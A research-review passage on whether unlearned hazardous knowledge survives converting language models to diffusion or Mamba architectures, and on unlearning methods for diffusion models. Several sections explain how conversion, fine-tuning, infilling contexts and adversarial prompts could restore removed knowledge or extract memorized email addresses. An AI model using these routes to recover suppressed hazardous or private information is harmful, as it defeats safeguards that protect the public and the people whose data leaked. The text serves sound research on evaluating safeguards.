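Bie and colleagues raised the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096. At that size, each training sequence was a single block and the model was an ordinary masked diffusion model. After training at that size for a long time, they reduced it to a small size such as 32, which makes generation faster. They then trained the models to follow instructions. The table compares these models with the autoregressive versions on the knowledge tests MMLU, TriviaQA and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

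| Test | Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| TriviaQA | 55.6 | 51.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| GPQA | 56.8 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |

The converted models kept most of the knowledge, and the larger one lost less of it. These are finished models, so differences in instruction training may explain some of the gaps. An earlier preview of the 100-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on TriviaQA, almost the same as Ling-flash, but only 41.9 on GPQA. Conversion may disturb multi-step reasoning more than recall of simple facts. If so, developers probably can't count on conversion to remove knowledge that an unlearning method left behind.

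The gradual route may also preserve unlearning better. Small increases in block size should keep the loss lower than an abrupt switch would, so training should make smaller changes to weights that already work, including those that suppress a subject. Nobody has compared the two routes on an unlearned model.

### Layers that conversion leaves alone

Peng and colleagues went further in trying to preserve the original model. Their method, REPR-ALIGN, keeps a frozen copy of the autoregressive model beside the one being converted. The frozen copy reads the intact text $x$ with causal attention, and the new model reads the masked text $\tilde{x}$ with bidirectional attention. An extra term in the loss pulls their activations together at each of the $N$ layers:

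$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(h_\theta^{(\ell)}(\tilde{x}),\,h_{\text{orig}}^{(\ell)}(x)\right)\right].$$

The first term measures how badly the model fills in masked tokens. The second term uses the cosine between two activation vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, regardless of their length. The team set $\lambda$ to 10 after trying smaller and larger values.

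Adding the extra term when converting Qwen3 models on about 50 billion tokens of programming data improved their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% at 1.7 billion. Results were better still with only 0.8 billion tokens of the same data, sampled repeatedly for the same number of steps. Freezing the token embeddings and the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each position separately) made training up to twice as fast and slightly improved the score.

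These scores all measure code writing, so they don't show whether the models kept their knowledge of history or virology. They do show that a model can learn to fill in masked tokens while most of its layers stay unchanged. Attention seems to be the part that has to change. When Yao and colleagues froze the whole inherited network, including attention, perplexity rose by 149 points, more than with any other change they tried.

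Bie and colleagues report that RND1, another converted model, would have lost much of its knowledge if its developers hadn't restrained updates to its dense layers. If those layers hold most of the facts, a recipe that protects them will also protect facts that an earlier developer tried to remove. Freezing weights guarantees that further training won't erase the information stored in them.

The same recipe may also preserve the suppression. By default, the code that Li and colleagues released for RMU changes one MLP matrix in each of layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. Freezing the MLP blocks would therefore freeze every weight that RMU had edited. It is less clear whether those edits would still work, because RMU trained them to respond to the activations that causal attention produces on hazardous text, and conversion changes those activations. Masks may also hide words that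 normally trigger the scrambling.

REPR-ALIGN's extra loss term could reinforce the suppression. If the frozen copy is an RMU model, its activations on hazardous text point in RMU's random direction, and the new model learns to reproduce that direction. But this happens only if the conversion corpus contains such text, and on those passages the other loss term trains the model to predict the hidden words correctly. The extra term also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the activations, and that size is part of how RMU disables the later layers. Gradient difference can change weights anywhere in the network, so freezing the MLP blocks would preserve only some of its edits.

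### Inherited pathways

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much activations change from one layer to the next in Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, Dream, a diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5, and LLaDA, which was trained by diffusion from the start. In LLaDA, activations hardly change through the first 13 layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau, and Dream's pattern closely follows Qwen2.5's through the whole network.

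This suggests that Dream still processes text much as the old model did. But it's weak evidence about which particular facts Dream stores, because Goel and colleagues compared patterns within each model, not the activations of one model with those of another. Two networks' activations could change at the same rate from layer to layer while the networks store different things. Diffusion training had changed something, since Dream kept about 78% of its performance when the team skipped two layers, while Qwen2.5 kept about 63%.

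Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Dream and a second 7-billion-parameter conversion, DiffuLLaMA (made from Llama 2), with their original models on four tasks. In two of the tasks, the answer depends mainly on the preceding text. The model has to work out which person in a short story receives something, or name a year later than a given one. In the other two, the answer depends on the whole text. The model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, or fill in a missing phrase that fits the words on both sides.

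For each model and task, the team estimated how much every connection between components contributes to the correct answer, and kept the top 1,000. They report the overlap between the old and new sets as a Jaccard index $J$, the number of shared connections divided by the number in either set. With 1,000 in each set, the number shared is

$$s=\frac{2000\,J}{1+J}.$$

The table gives $s$ and the average layer at which the important connections lie.

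| Task | Shared, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Shared, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Average layer, Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient in a story | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Arithmetic target | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the inherited pathways on tasks that depend on the preceding text, and reorganizes them on tasks that depend on the whole text. The layer figures support this better than the overlaps in important connections do. In both families, processing for the last two tasks moved to the first few layers. But even on the first two tasks, the original and converted models shared fewer than half of their important connections, and Dream shared more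 with Qwen2.5 on the missing-phrase task than on the story task.

The shared connections seem to matter. Removing them cut accuracy on the story task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections, chosen at random, left it at 92.4%. A converted model can therefore have many new pathways and still depend on the old ones.

None of the four tasks tests recall of a fact from the weights. A question about Hsiao's father most resembles the first two, because everything the model needs to look up the answer comes before the answer. If the resemblance holds, an unlearned model would probably keep some of the pathways to the hidden fact after conversion, and perhaps some of the pathways that block it. Kong and colleagues analysed only examples that both the old and the new model got right. The old model gets almost every question about an unlearned subject wrong, so their method would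 need adapting for such subjects.

### Three outcomes for an unlearned model

Conversion could leave an unlearned model in one of three states. Researchers can't always distinguish these states by a test score alone, so they would also need to compare how quickly the model relearns the knowledge with how quickly a converted model that never had it learns it.

| Outcome | Score on the removed subject | Relearning |
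|---|---|---|
| Suppression and hidden knowledge both carry over | Low | Faster than the comparison model |
| Suppression breaks | High | Not needed |
| Knowledge is lost | Low | No faster than the comparison model |

The similarity between Dream and Qwen2.5 favours the first outcome. So do recipes that freeze or limit changes to the layers that RMU edits, and Dang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on WikiText did not bring back hazardous knowledge. In all three cases, the weights responsible for the suppression changed little, or training did not push them to change.

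*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes an autoregressive model that had unlearned a set of news articles but had also become worse at answering questions in general. The researchers then fine-tuned it on general instructions and answers, which were unlikely to include the articles. Both its MMLU score and its knowledge of the articles recovered. The fine-tuning may only have restored the model's ability to answer questions, but the articles' content must already have been in the weights. Developers usually give converted models the same kind of instruction training, so unlearned knowledge that does not return during conversion could still return during that training.

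*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied gradient ascent unlearning to Yi-6B. Quantization to 4 bits, altered prompts and jailbreaks did not restore what the model had lost, but retraining its weights did. Conversion also retrains the weights, so it could also restore what a model has unlearned.

The size of the updates also suggests that conversion could undo unlearning. Peng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, at least 30 times what common benchmarks use for unlearning. With their optimizer, one step at that rate can move a weight by roughly 0.0003. Gradient difference moved the weights of Llama 2 7B by an average of only 0.00003 in total, so a few steps of conversion could change the weights far more than unlearning did. Large changes don't necessarily undo small ones, since they may be in unrelated directions, and conversion can't change frozen layers. But a removal that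 depends on finely adjusted attention weights, as layered unlearning did in the toy transformer, looks especially vulnerable.

The evidence for the third outcome comes mainly from conversions that went badly. Bie and colleagues warn that switching directly can severely damage a model's knowledge, and the RND1 team saw forgetting when they let the dense layers change freely. A developer who wanted the hidden knowledge to disappear could skip the precautions against forgetting, but that would put everything else the model knows at risk too. Developers who want a good model will keep taking those precautions, so deliberate conversions are more likely to end in one of the first two outcomes.

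Whether an RMU edit survives conversion probably depends on the recipe. The edit has a fair chance of surviving, along with the knowledge it hides, if the MLP blocks are frozen and the training text is unrelated to the unlearned subject. The suppression is unlikely to hold if training can change every weight and uses a broad corpus.

A direct test would require converting the unfiltered model, the filtered one and an unlearned copy of the unfiltered one, which would cost only about $7,500 in total. Peng and colleagues ran their main comparison for 200,000 steps of 96 sequences, or about 14 billion tokens at the average length of their data. Converting a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter one on that much text would take about 760 exaFLOPs, including the frozen copy's share, and cost roughly $2,500 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. A general-purpose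 model might need more conversion text than Peng and colleagues' programming models did, which would raise the cost in proportion.

### Relearning from the conversion corpus

Even if conversion left both the knowledge and its suppression intact, an unlearned model could learn the subject again from the text used for conversion. Filtered models have no hidden knowledge to recover, but they can also learn from hazardous documents in that text, just as they could have during pretraining.

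Suppose a developer converts a filtered model by training it on 50 billion tokens, 0.1% of which are hazardous. The corpus would contain 50 million hazardous tokens, about a sixth of the 305 million in the heaviest relearning test in *Deep Ignorance*. That test went through its papers twice, so the conversion corpus would contain about a third as much distinct hazardous text. A conversion as long as Dream's, which used 0.6 trillion tokens, would include 600 million hazardous tokens at the same rate, nearly twice as many as the test.

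The comparison may overstate the danger, because O'Brien and colleagues trained only on relevant papers, while a conversion corpus would mix the hazardous passages with a thousand times as much other text. The model would also spend part of its training learning to fill in masks. But diffusion models may learn more from repeated documents, and the updates are large. Nobody has measured the net effect.

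An unlearned model needs far less text to recover lost knowledge. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, five samples of cybersecurity text, about 5,000 tokens at most, restored most of the lost biology knowledge. At the same 0.1% rate, Peng and colleagues' smaller corpus of 0.8 billion tokens would contain 800,000 hazardous tokens, or 160 times as many. Dilution matters here too, but the margin is much wider.

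Using a smaller corpus reduces the number of hazardous documents but not necessarily how often the model trains on them. In 14 billion tokens of training, a model would train on each passage in Peng and colleagues' smaller corpus, including any hazardous ones, about 17 times. It would train on most documents in the full 50-billion-token corpus once or not at all. Whether the model learns a fact stated in only a few places therefore depends more on chance when the corpus is small and unfiltered. The corpus will probably omit the fact, but if it doesn't, the model will learn it thoroughly.

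The subject of the conversion corpus matters more than its size. Programming data contains little virology, so it should be a fairly safe choice for a model filtered for biology, but it could be a poor choice for a model filtered for cybersecurity because it may include code that exploits software flaws.

A developer who filtered the original corpus can easily run the same filter on the conversion text. But many teams convert models they did not train, and they could undo a filter without knowing it existed.

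### From transformers to Mamba

Developers can keep much of a transformer when they convert it into a state-space model such as Mamba, because both alternate between a component that mixes information across positions and an MLP block. They only have to replace the mixing component.

Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, replaced it in two stages. In a transformer, every position $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which the layer computes with three weight matrices. Attention compares the query with all the earlier keys through an exponential and uses the results to average the values. The first stage trains a small new function $\phi$ so that $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$ approximates the exponential. Without the exponential, the layer no longer has to look back at every earlier token. Leaving out a normalizing factor, it can keep a running state $S$:

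$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top},\qquad y_i=\phi(q_i)^{\top}S_i.$$

Mamba's own update has the same shape,

$$S_i=\Lambda_i\odot S_{i-1}+B_i\,x_i^{\top},\qquad y_i=C_i^{\top}S_i,$$

where $\Lambda_i$ controls how quickly the state fades. The second stage therefore starts with $\phi(k_i)$ as $B_i$, $\phi(q_i)$ as $C_i$, the old value $v_i$ as $x_i$, and every entry of $\Lambda_i$ equal to 1, so that nothing fades. Mamba's other parts, a gate and a convolution, begin with settings that have no effect. The team then fine-tuned the whole model.

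The new model inherited its MLP blocks and its query, key and value matrices. The function $\phi$, the fading and the other Mamba parts were new. The model converted from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter transformer, reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with the original's 13.86. It fell further behind on some tasks that require finding information given earlier in the prompt, which is a different ability from recalling facts stored in the weights.

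An unlearned transformer converted this way would start with all its MLP weights, including RMU's edits and any knowledge those edits conceal. The new mixing component also approximates the old one from the start, so the edited layers would receive nearly the same inputs as before. Suppression should therefore be more likely to survive than in a conversion to diffusion, at least until the final fine-tuning. That stage can change every weight, and Moudgil and colleagues used general web text, from which the model could relearn a removed subject.

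Changing the architecture and the objective together degrades the model much more. In *DreamingGoose*, Boesch, Wee and Stranzl (2026) turned Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent diffusion models. They kept the embeddings, MLP blocks and output layer frozen throughout, and replaced all the attention with randomly initialized recurrent cells. They first trained these cells to imitate the original on 2.36 million distinct tokens of lowercase Wikipedia text. After this step, and before any diffusion training, the larger model's perplexity was 2.3 times the original's on new text of the same kind, about 18 times on ordinary English prose, and about 900 times on code.

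The frozen layers were identical to Qwen3's, so any programming knowledge stored there was intact, even though this model would appear to have lost most of Qwen3's programming knowledge on any ordinary test. The new cells had never learned to pass those layers the right inputs. Training the cells further on a broader range of text might make much of that knowledge usable again. Boesch and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they trained on very little text, but the result is a clear reason not to treat a low score after conversion as proof that knowledge has been removed.

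The safest starting point is a student with random weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start their Mamba students this way in *Attention Bridge*. They first train the student's $B$ and $C$ to match the teacher's keys and queries, through a small network they discard afterwards, rather than relying on the teacher's outputs alone. Other methods they describe align whole attention matrices and hidden activations.

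Training a student to match an unlearned teacher's internal activations could pass on knowledge that distillation from outputs would not, because the activations may still contain information about a removed subject when the final predictions contain almost none. RMU, for example, leaves the layers before its edits unchanged, so the keys and queries there are the same as in the original model. How much factual knowledge a student could extract from them is unknown, and it may be very little. Until someone measures it, a developer distilling an unlearned transformer into Mamba would be safer matching only the outputs.

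## Unlearning applied directly to diffusion language models

A developer who is unsure whether a removal will survive conversion could convert the model first and unlearn afterwards. Older unlearning methods need only a small change to run on a diffusion model. Lee, Jeong and colleagues adapted gradient difference, NPO and four other methods by replacing the next-token loss in each with the masked-diffusion loss on the answer, leaving the question visible.

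Reports differ on how well unlearning works on diffusion language models. According to Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), methods that update the weights make these models collapse at standard learning rates. Their alternative, TimeROME-DLM, changes the model's processing during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights could run the model without the edit. Garber and Tirer tried several learning rates for each older method and got working models, though these usually lost some permitted knowledge.

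### Answering with the question masked

Lee and colleagues also proposed a method designed for diffusion models, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), in May 2026. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can fill in an answer even when the question itself consists of masks. The difference between its predictions with and without the question shows what it knows about that question in particular, and MDU trains the difference away. For a question $x$ and a partly masked answer $\tilde{y}$ with masked positions $H$, the forget loss is

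$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F,\,t,\,H}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\,i}_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde{y})\;\Big\|\;\frac{1}{Z_i}\,p^{\,i}_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid \mathbf{m},\tilde{y})^{\tau}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the question with every token masked, $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before unlearning, and $Z_i$ makes the target probabilities sum to 1. If there is a retain set, MDU adds the usual training loss on it.

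For example, one question asks for the name of the leadership author born in Taipei on a certain date. If the partly finished answer is "The author's full name is" followed by masks, the trained model fills in "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" when the question is visible. With the question masked, LLaDA completed the sentence with "Rizvi Alvi", born in Karachi. MDU pulls the first prediction towards the second. The words "full name is" are easy to predict with or without the question, so the loss hardly affects them.

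The temperature $\tau$, between 0 and 1, controls how flat the target is. Suppose the model gives three possible names probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 when the question is masked. These are the targets at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.5$ they become 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and at $\tau=0$ all three are equal. MDU with $\tau=0$ is therefore the same as maximum entropy, which Yuan and colleagues designed for autoregressive models.

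### Results on TOFU

Lee and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on all 200 of *TOFU*'s invented authors, then made them unlearn 20 and retain the other 180. Garber and Tirer did the same. The initial training was very long in both studies, with 1,000 passes over the data for LLaDA and 300 for Dream.

The main score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order. The version that Garber and Tirer used divides its length by that of the true answer. "The author's full name is Rizvi Alvi" shares five of seven words with the truth and scores about 0.71, although the name is wrong. These are the results from Lee and colleagues:

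| Method | LLaDA, forget set | LLaDA, retain set | Dream, forget set | Dream, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Gradient difference | 0.533 | 0.676 | 0.426 | 0.783 |
| NPO | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| SimNPO | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.297 | 0.853 |
| WGA | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
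| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

WGA is gradient ascent with a separate weight for each token, which limits the damage. On LLaDA it suppressed the forgotten answers far better than NPO or SimNPO did, but MDU with $\tau=0$ did better still and left the retain score almost unchanged. This is a good result for maximum entropy, an older objective that needed no new target to work on a diffusion model, but it doesn't show that masking the question helps.

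Better evidence for masking the question comes from RWKU, a benchmark about real people, such as Bruce Lee, whom the models knew from pretraining. It has no retain set, so preserving related knowledge depends on the forget loss alone. On LLaDA, $\tau=0$ lowered the basic forget score from 0.488 to 0.015 but cut the score on neighbouring facts from 0.551 to 0.330. With $\tau=1$, the forget score was 0.108 and the neighbouring score was 0.431. With NPO, the two scores were 0.085 and 0.252.

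The answers also depend on the temperature. When Lee and colleagues asked for the birth date of another invented author, Rajeev Majumdar, the $\tau=0$ model produced gibberish, while the $\tau=1$ model gave a fluent answer with the wrong day and month but the right year. A low overlap score can hide correct details like that year, and it can also exaggerate forgetting. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had trained on any of the invented authors, so a score of 0.069 suggests that the model answers abnormally, not that it knows less than a model that never encountered them.

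### Two faults and a remedy

In October 2026, Garber and Tirer identified two faults in MDU. One is that the target can still contain the fact to be forgotten. MDU masks the question but hides only a random part of the answer, so if the answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", "Yun-Hwa" may remain visible. The original model can then guess "Hsiao" without the question, and the loss trains the new model to do the same. Masking the whole answer when computing the target fixes this.

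The other fault is that MDU pushes least where the model is most certain. Suppose the model gives the true token probability $q$, the target gives it $p$, and all other tokens share the remainder equally. The push on the true token's score is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$$

for MDU. The factor $1-q$ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence changes the push to $q-p$, which stays large. With a uniform target over LLaDA's 126,464 tokens, the two compare as follows:

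| Probability of the true token | Push with MDU's order | Push with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.999 |

MDU pushes harder until the probability reaches about 0.93. But after 1,000 passes over *TOFU*, LLaDA gave the true token a probability above 0.99 at 77% of the positions that Garber and Tirer checked. Nine passes of unlearning reduced that share to 19% with MDU's order and to 0.9% with the order reversed. The difference may be smaller for facts that a model learned from a few pretraining documents, since it would initially give the true tokens lower probabilities.

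Garber and Tirer combined both changes in Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning. The table gives their own results, with $\tau=1$ for both versions of MDU:

| Method | LLaDA, forget set | LLaDA, retain set | Dream, forget set | Dream, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Gradient difference | 0.407 | 0.510 | 0.717 | 0.838 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 0.622 | 0.039 | 0.797 |
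| SimNPO | 0.151 | 0.615 | 0.016 | 0.786 |
| WGA | 0.042 | 0.485 | 0.033 | 0.706 |
| MDU | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
| Enhanced MDU | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

The enhanced version kept nearly all of LLaDA's permitted knowledge and about nine-tenths of Dream's. Its advantage in forgetting is smaller than its advantage in retention. On LLaDA, either change alone lowered the forget score to about 0.03, but the retain scores were only 0.644 and 0.409. The argument about weak pushes doesn't explain why combining the two changes mainly protected permitted knowledge.

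Older methods also performed much better in Garber and Tirer's study than in the earlier one by Lee and colleagues. On Dream, SimNPO left a score of 0.016, compared with 0.297 in the earlier study. The choice of training settings may therefore explain much of the apparent failure of autoregressive methods on diffusion models.

Garber and Tirer could not reproduce the published MDU results, partly because Lee and colleagues had not released their trained models or all their settings. On LLaDA, the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the published retain score of 0.868 is for a temperature of $\tau=0$. The published score for $\tau=1$ is 0.511, close to the 0.467 that Garber and Tirer obtained. On Dream, the published retain score at $\tau=1$ is 0.903 and Garber and Tirer's is 0.394, a gap that temperature can't explain. The released code may account for some of it, because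 by default it used *TOFU*'s evaluation questions as the retain set.

### Silence on forgotten subjects

The enhanced method scores so low mostly because the models give empty answers. LLaDA left 71.8% of the questions on forgotten authors blank, and Dream 99.0%, but both answered at least 99.5% of the other questions. Garber and Tirer argue that an empty answer is safer than a fluent one, which may leak the fact or state a false one convincingly. That's reasonable for a chatbot, but if a model gives empty answers about exactly 20 authors, its output still distinguishes them from the rest, and anyone could discover which authors its developer had removed.

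Another of Garber and Tirer's measures is harder for a model to satisfy by giving no answer. They hide random parts of the true answer, show the model the rest along with the question, and record the probability it assigns to the hidden tokens. That probability fell from 0.337 to 0.008 on LLaDA and from 0.837 to 0.001 on Dream, whereas MDU left it at 0.153 and 0.326. The suppression also held when they reworded the questions, with overlap scores of 0.090 and 0.008.

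Forgetting was less complete on RWKU. The enhanced method lowered the basic forget score from 0.484 to 0.120 on LLaDA and from 0.425 to 0.104 on Dream. On prompts designed to get around the unlearning, the scores were 0.141 and 0.149. On Dream, the score on harder questions about neighbouring facts fell from 0.361 to 0.152, so the method also removed much knowledge it should have kept.

### Dependence on generation settings

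Anyone running a diffusion language model must choose the initial length of the answer and the number of steps for unmasking it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning* (ICML 2026) that the apparent success of unlearning depends heavily on such settings. Garber and Tirer therefore tested six combinations of answer length and step count. MDU's forget score ranged from 0.113 to 0.171 on LLaDA and from 0.210 to 0.270 on Dream. The enhanced version stayed between 0.025 and 0.037 on LLaDA and at zero on Dream.

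The number of steps also affects how often a model reproduces its training text exactly. Suppose it has to fill in two tokens, $A$ and $B$, from the context $c$. If it fills both in at once, it predicts each without seeing the other. If it starts with $A$, it can use $A$ to predict $B$. The probabilities of getting both right satisfy

$$p(A\mid c)\,p(B\mid c)\;\le\;p(A\mid c)\,p(B\mid c,A),$$

provided that seeing the correct $A$ never makes the correct $B$ less likely. If $A$ has probability 0.5 and $B$ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 once $A$ is visible, exact recall rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The theorem on sampling resolution by Luo and colleagues extends this to any number of tokens. With a fixed order of unmasking, splitting the steps more finely never lowers the probability of exact recall.

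In the Enron test, LLaDA filled in everything in one step or one token at a time. With one step, it had at least an even chance of reproducing each of 9 of the 3,000 email addresses at least once within 10,000 attempts. With one token at a time, the number of such addresses rose to 179. A developer who tests only at a fast setting, with few steps, could therefore badly underestimate what the model can recite.

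However, the theorem's assumption may fail after unlearning. If unlearning has taught a model to produce nonsense whenever part of a forgotten answer appears, showing it the correct $A$ could make $B$ less likely. More steps might then not reveal more, so it is safest to test unlearned models at several settings.

### What left-to-right tests miss

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that diffusion models tend to reproduce unlearned information when informative text surrounds the gap. Most tests only put a question before the answer. Let $\ell$ be the text before a gap and $r$ the text after it, and compare the true answer $a$ with a false one $b$. By Bayes' rule,

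$$\frac{p(a\mid \ell,r)}{p(b\mid \ell,r)}=\frac{p(a\mid \ell)}{p(b\mid \ell)}\times\frac{p(r\mid a,\ell)}{p(r\mid b,\ell)}.$$

A left-to-right test measures only the first factor on the right-hand side. Suppose unlearning has made the true answer, "civil engineer", 1,000 times less likely than "baker" after a question about Hsiao's father. If the later text is 5,000 times more likely with "civil engineer" than with "baker", the true answer becomes five times more likely than "baker". A diffusion model's predictions need not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it is trained to fill gaps like this one, where later text is visible.

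Counting the possible contexts shows how much else a test could miss. In a ten-token answer, a left-to-right model predicts each token from one context, which makes ten in all. A diffusion model may predict a token with any combination of the other nine visible, which makes $10\times 2^9=5{,}120$ cases. Unlearning itself covers few of them. Garber and Tirer gave LLaDA ten passes over the forget set, so each answer appeared with about ten random masks. With a mask ratio drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a mask hides only the last of ten tokens is

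$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)^9\,dt=\frac{1}{110},$$

or about 9% over ten passes. Suppression in that case has to generalize from other masks.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, measured how much the text after a gap helps to recover what is missing. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream for five passes over Enron emails, without any unlearning, and then tried to extract addresses from the models. LLaDA recovered 1.95% of the addresses when given 50 tokens before the gap, and 6.33% when given 25 tokens on each side. When only the address was missing, it recovered 40.5%. The original LLaDA, without the fine-tuning, recovered 1.4% in that test, so few of the addresses could be guessed from the surrounding text alone.

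These results qualify the finding by Luo and colleagues that diffusion models leak less personal data. Their prompts contained only the text before each address. With that kind of prompt, Wang and Asokan also found that LLaDA recovered fewer addresses (16.3%) than the similar-sized Llama 2 (35.9%). LLaDA exceeded 35.9% when it could also use the text after each address. But Llama 2 can use the later text too, by making 16 guesses and keeping the one that fits best, which raised its recovery to about 50%.

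Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* that the many possible masks also help an outsider find out whether a particular text was in the training data. A developer testing an unlearned diffusion model should therefore put the masked gap at the start, middle and end of ordinary documents, and give the same documents to a model that never learned the facts. Without that comparison, the unlearned model might answer correctly only because the surrounding text gives the answer away.

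To make unlearning withstand such prompts, Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a second language model to write contexts meant to bring the forgotten facts back, and train the diffusion model with reinforcement learning not to reveal them. They report that this also protects against contexts not used in training. But because the training rewards the model based on its outputs, it may suppress the facts in more contexts without removing them.

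### LLaDA and Dream compared

Dream started as an autoregressive model, whereas LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so Dream might respond better to unlearning methods designed for autoregressive models. The evidence is mixed. In Garber and Tirer's results, NPO and SimNPO left much less of the material to be forgotten in Dream than in LLaDA, and Dream kept a larger share of its permitted knowledge. But gradient difference worked worse on Dream, and Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models with NPO.

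The memorization results are also mixed. When only the private detail was missing, LLaDA recovered 40.5% of email addresses and Dream 10.8%, but Dream recovered more phone numbers, 35.8% compared with 28.9%. The models also differ in size and pretraining data, and in the *TOFU* studies they had different amounts of fine-tuning, so these differences can't be attributed to conversion. To isolate the effect of conversion, researchers would need to train one diffusion model from scratch and convert another of the same size, using the same data.

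The experiments on Dream show that a converted model can still respond to unlearning, so a developer could apply unlearning again if conversion had undone it.

### Missing relearning tests

The main experiments in both MDU studies used TOFU and RWKU, not WMDP, and neither team fine-tuned its unlearned models to see whether the facts returned. The abstract of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' study describes tests with new contexts but doesn't mention relearning or WMDP. The low scores on diffusion models are therefore comparable to RMU's scores on Llama 3.1 8B before the model was fine-tuned on 50 documents, which restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge.

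Wang and Asokan came closest to testing the effect of later training, though they studied memorized rather than unlearned text. They fine-tuned LLaDA on the Enron emails, then trained it further on general instructions and answers. After this further training, the model recovered fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before. Ordinary further training evidently doesn't reliably erase what a diffusion model has memorized.

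Garber and Tirer plan to release their unlearned models, which would make a held-out relearning test easier to run. The test would also need a LLaDA trained only on the 180 retained authors for comparison.
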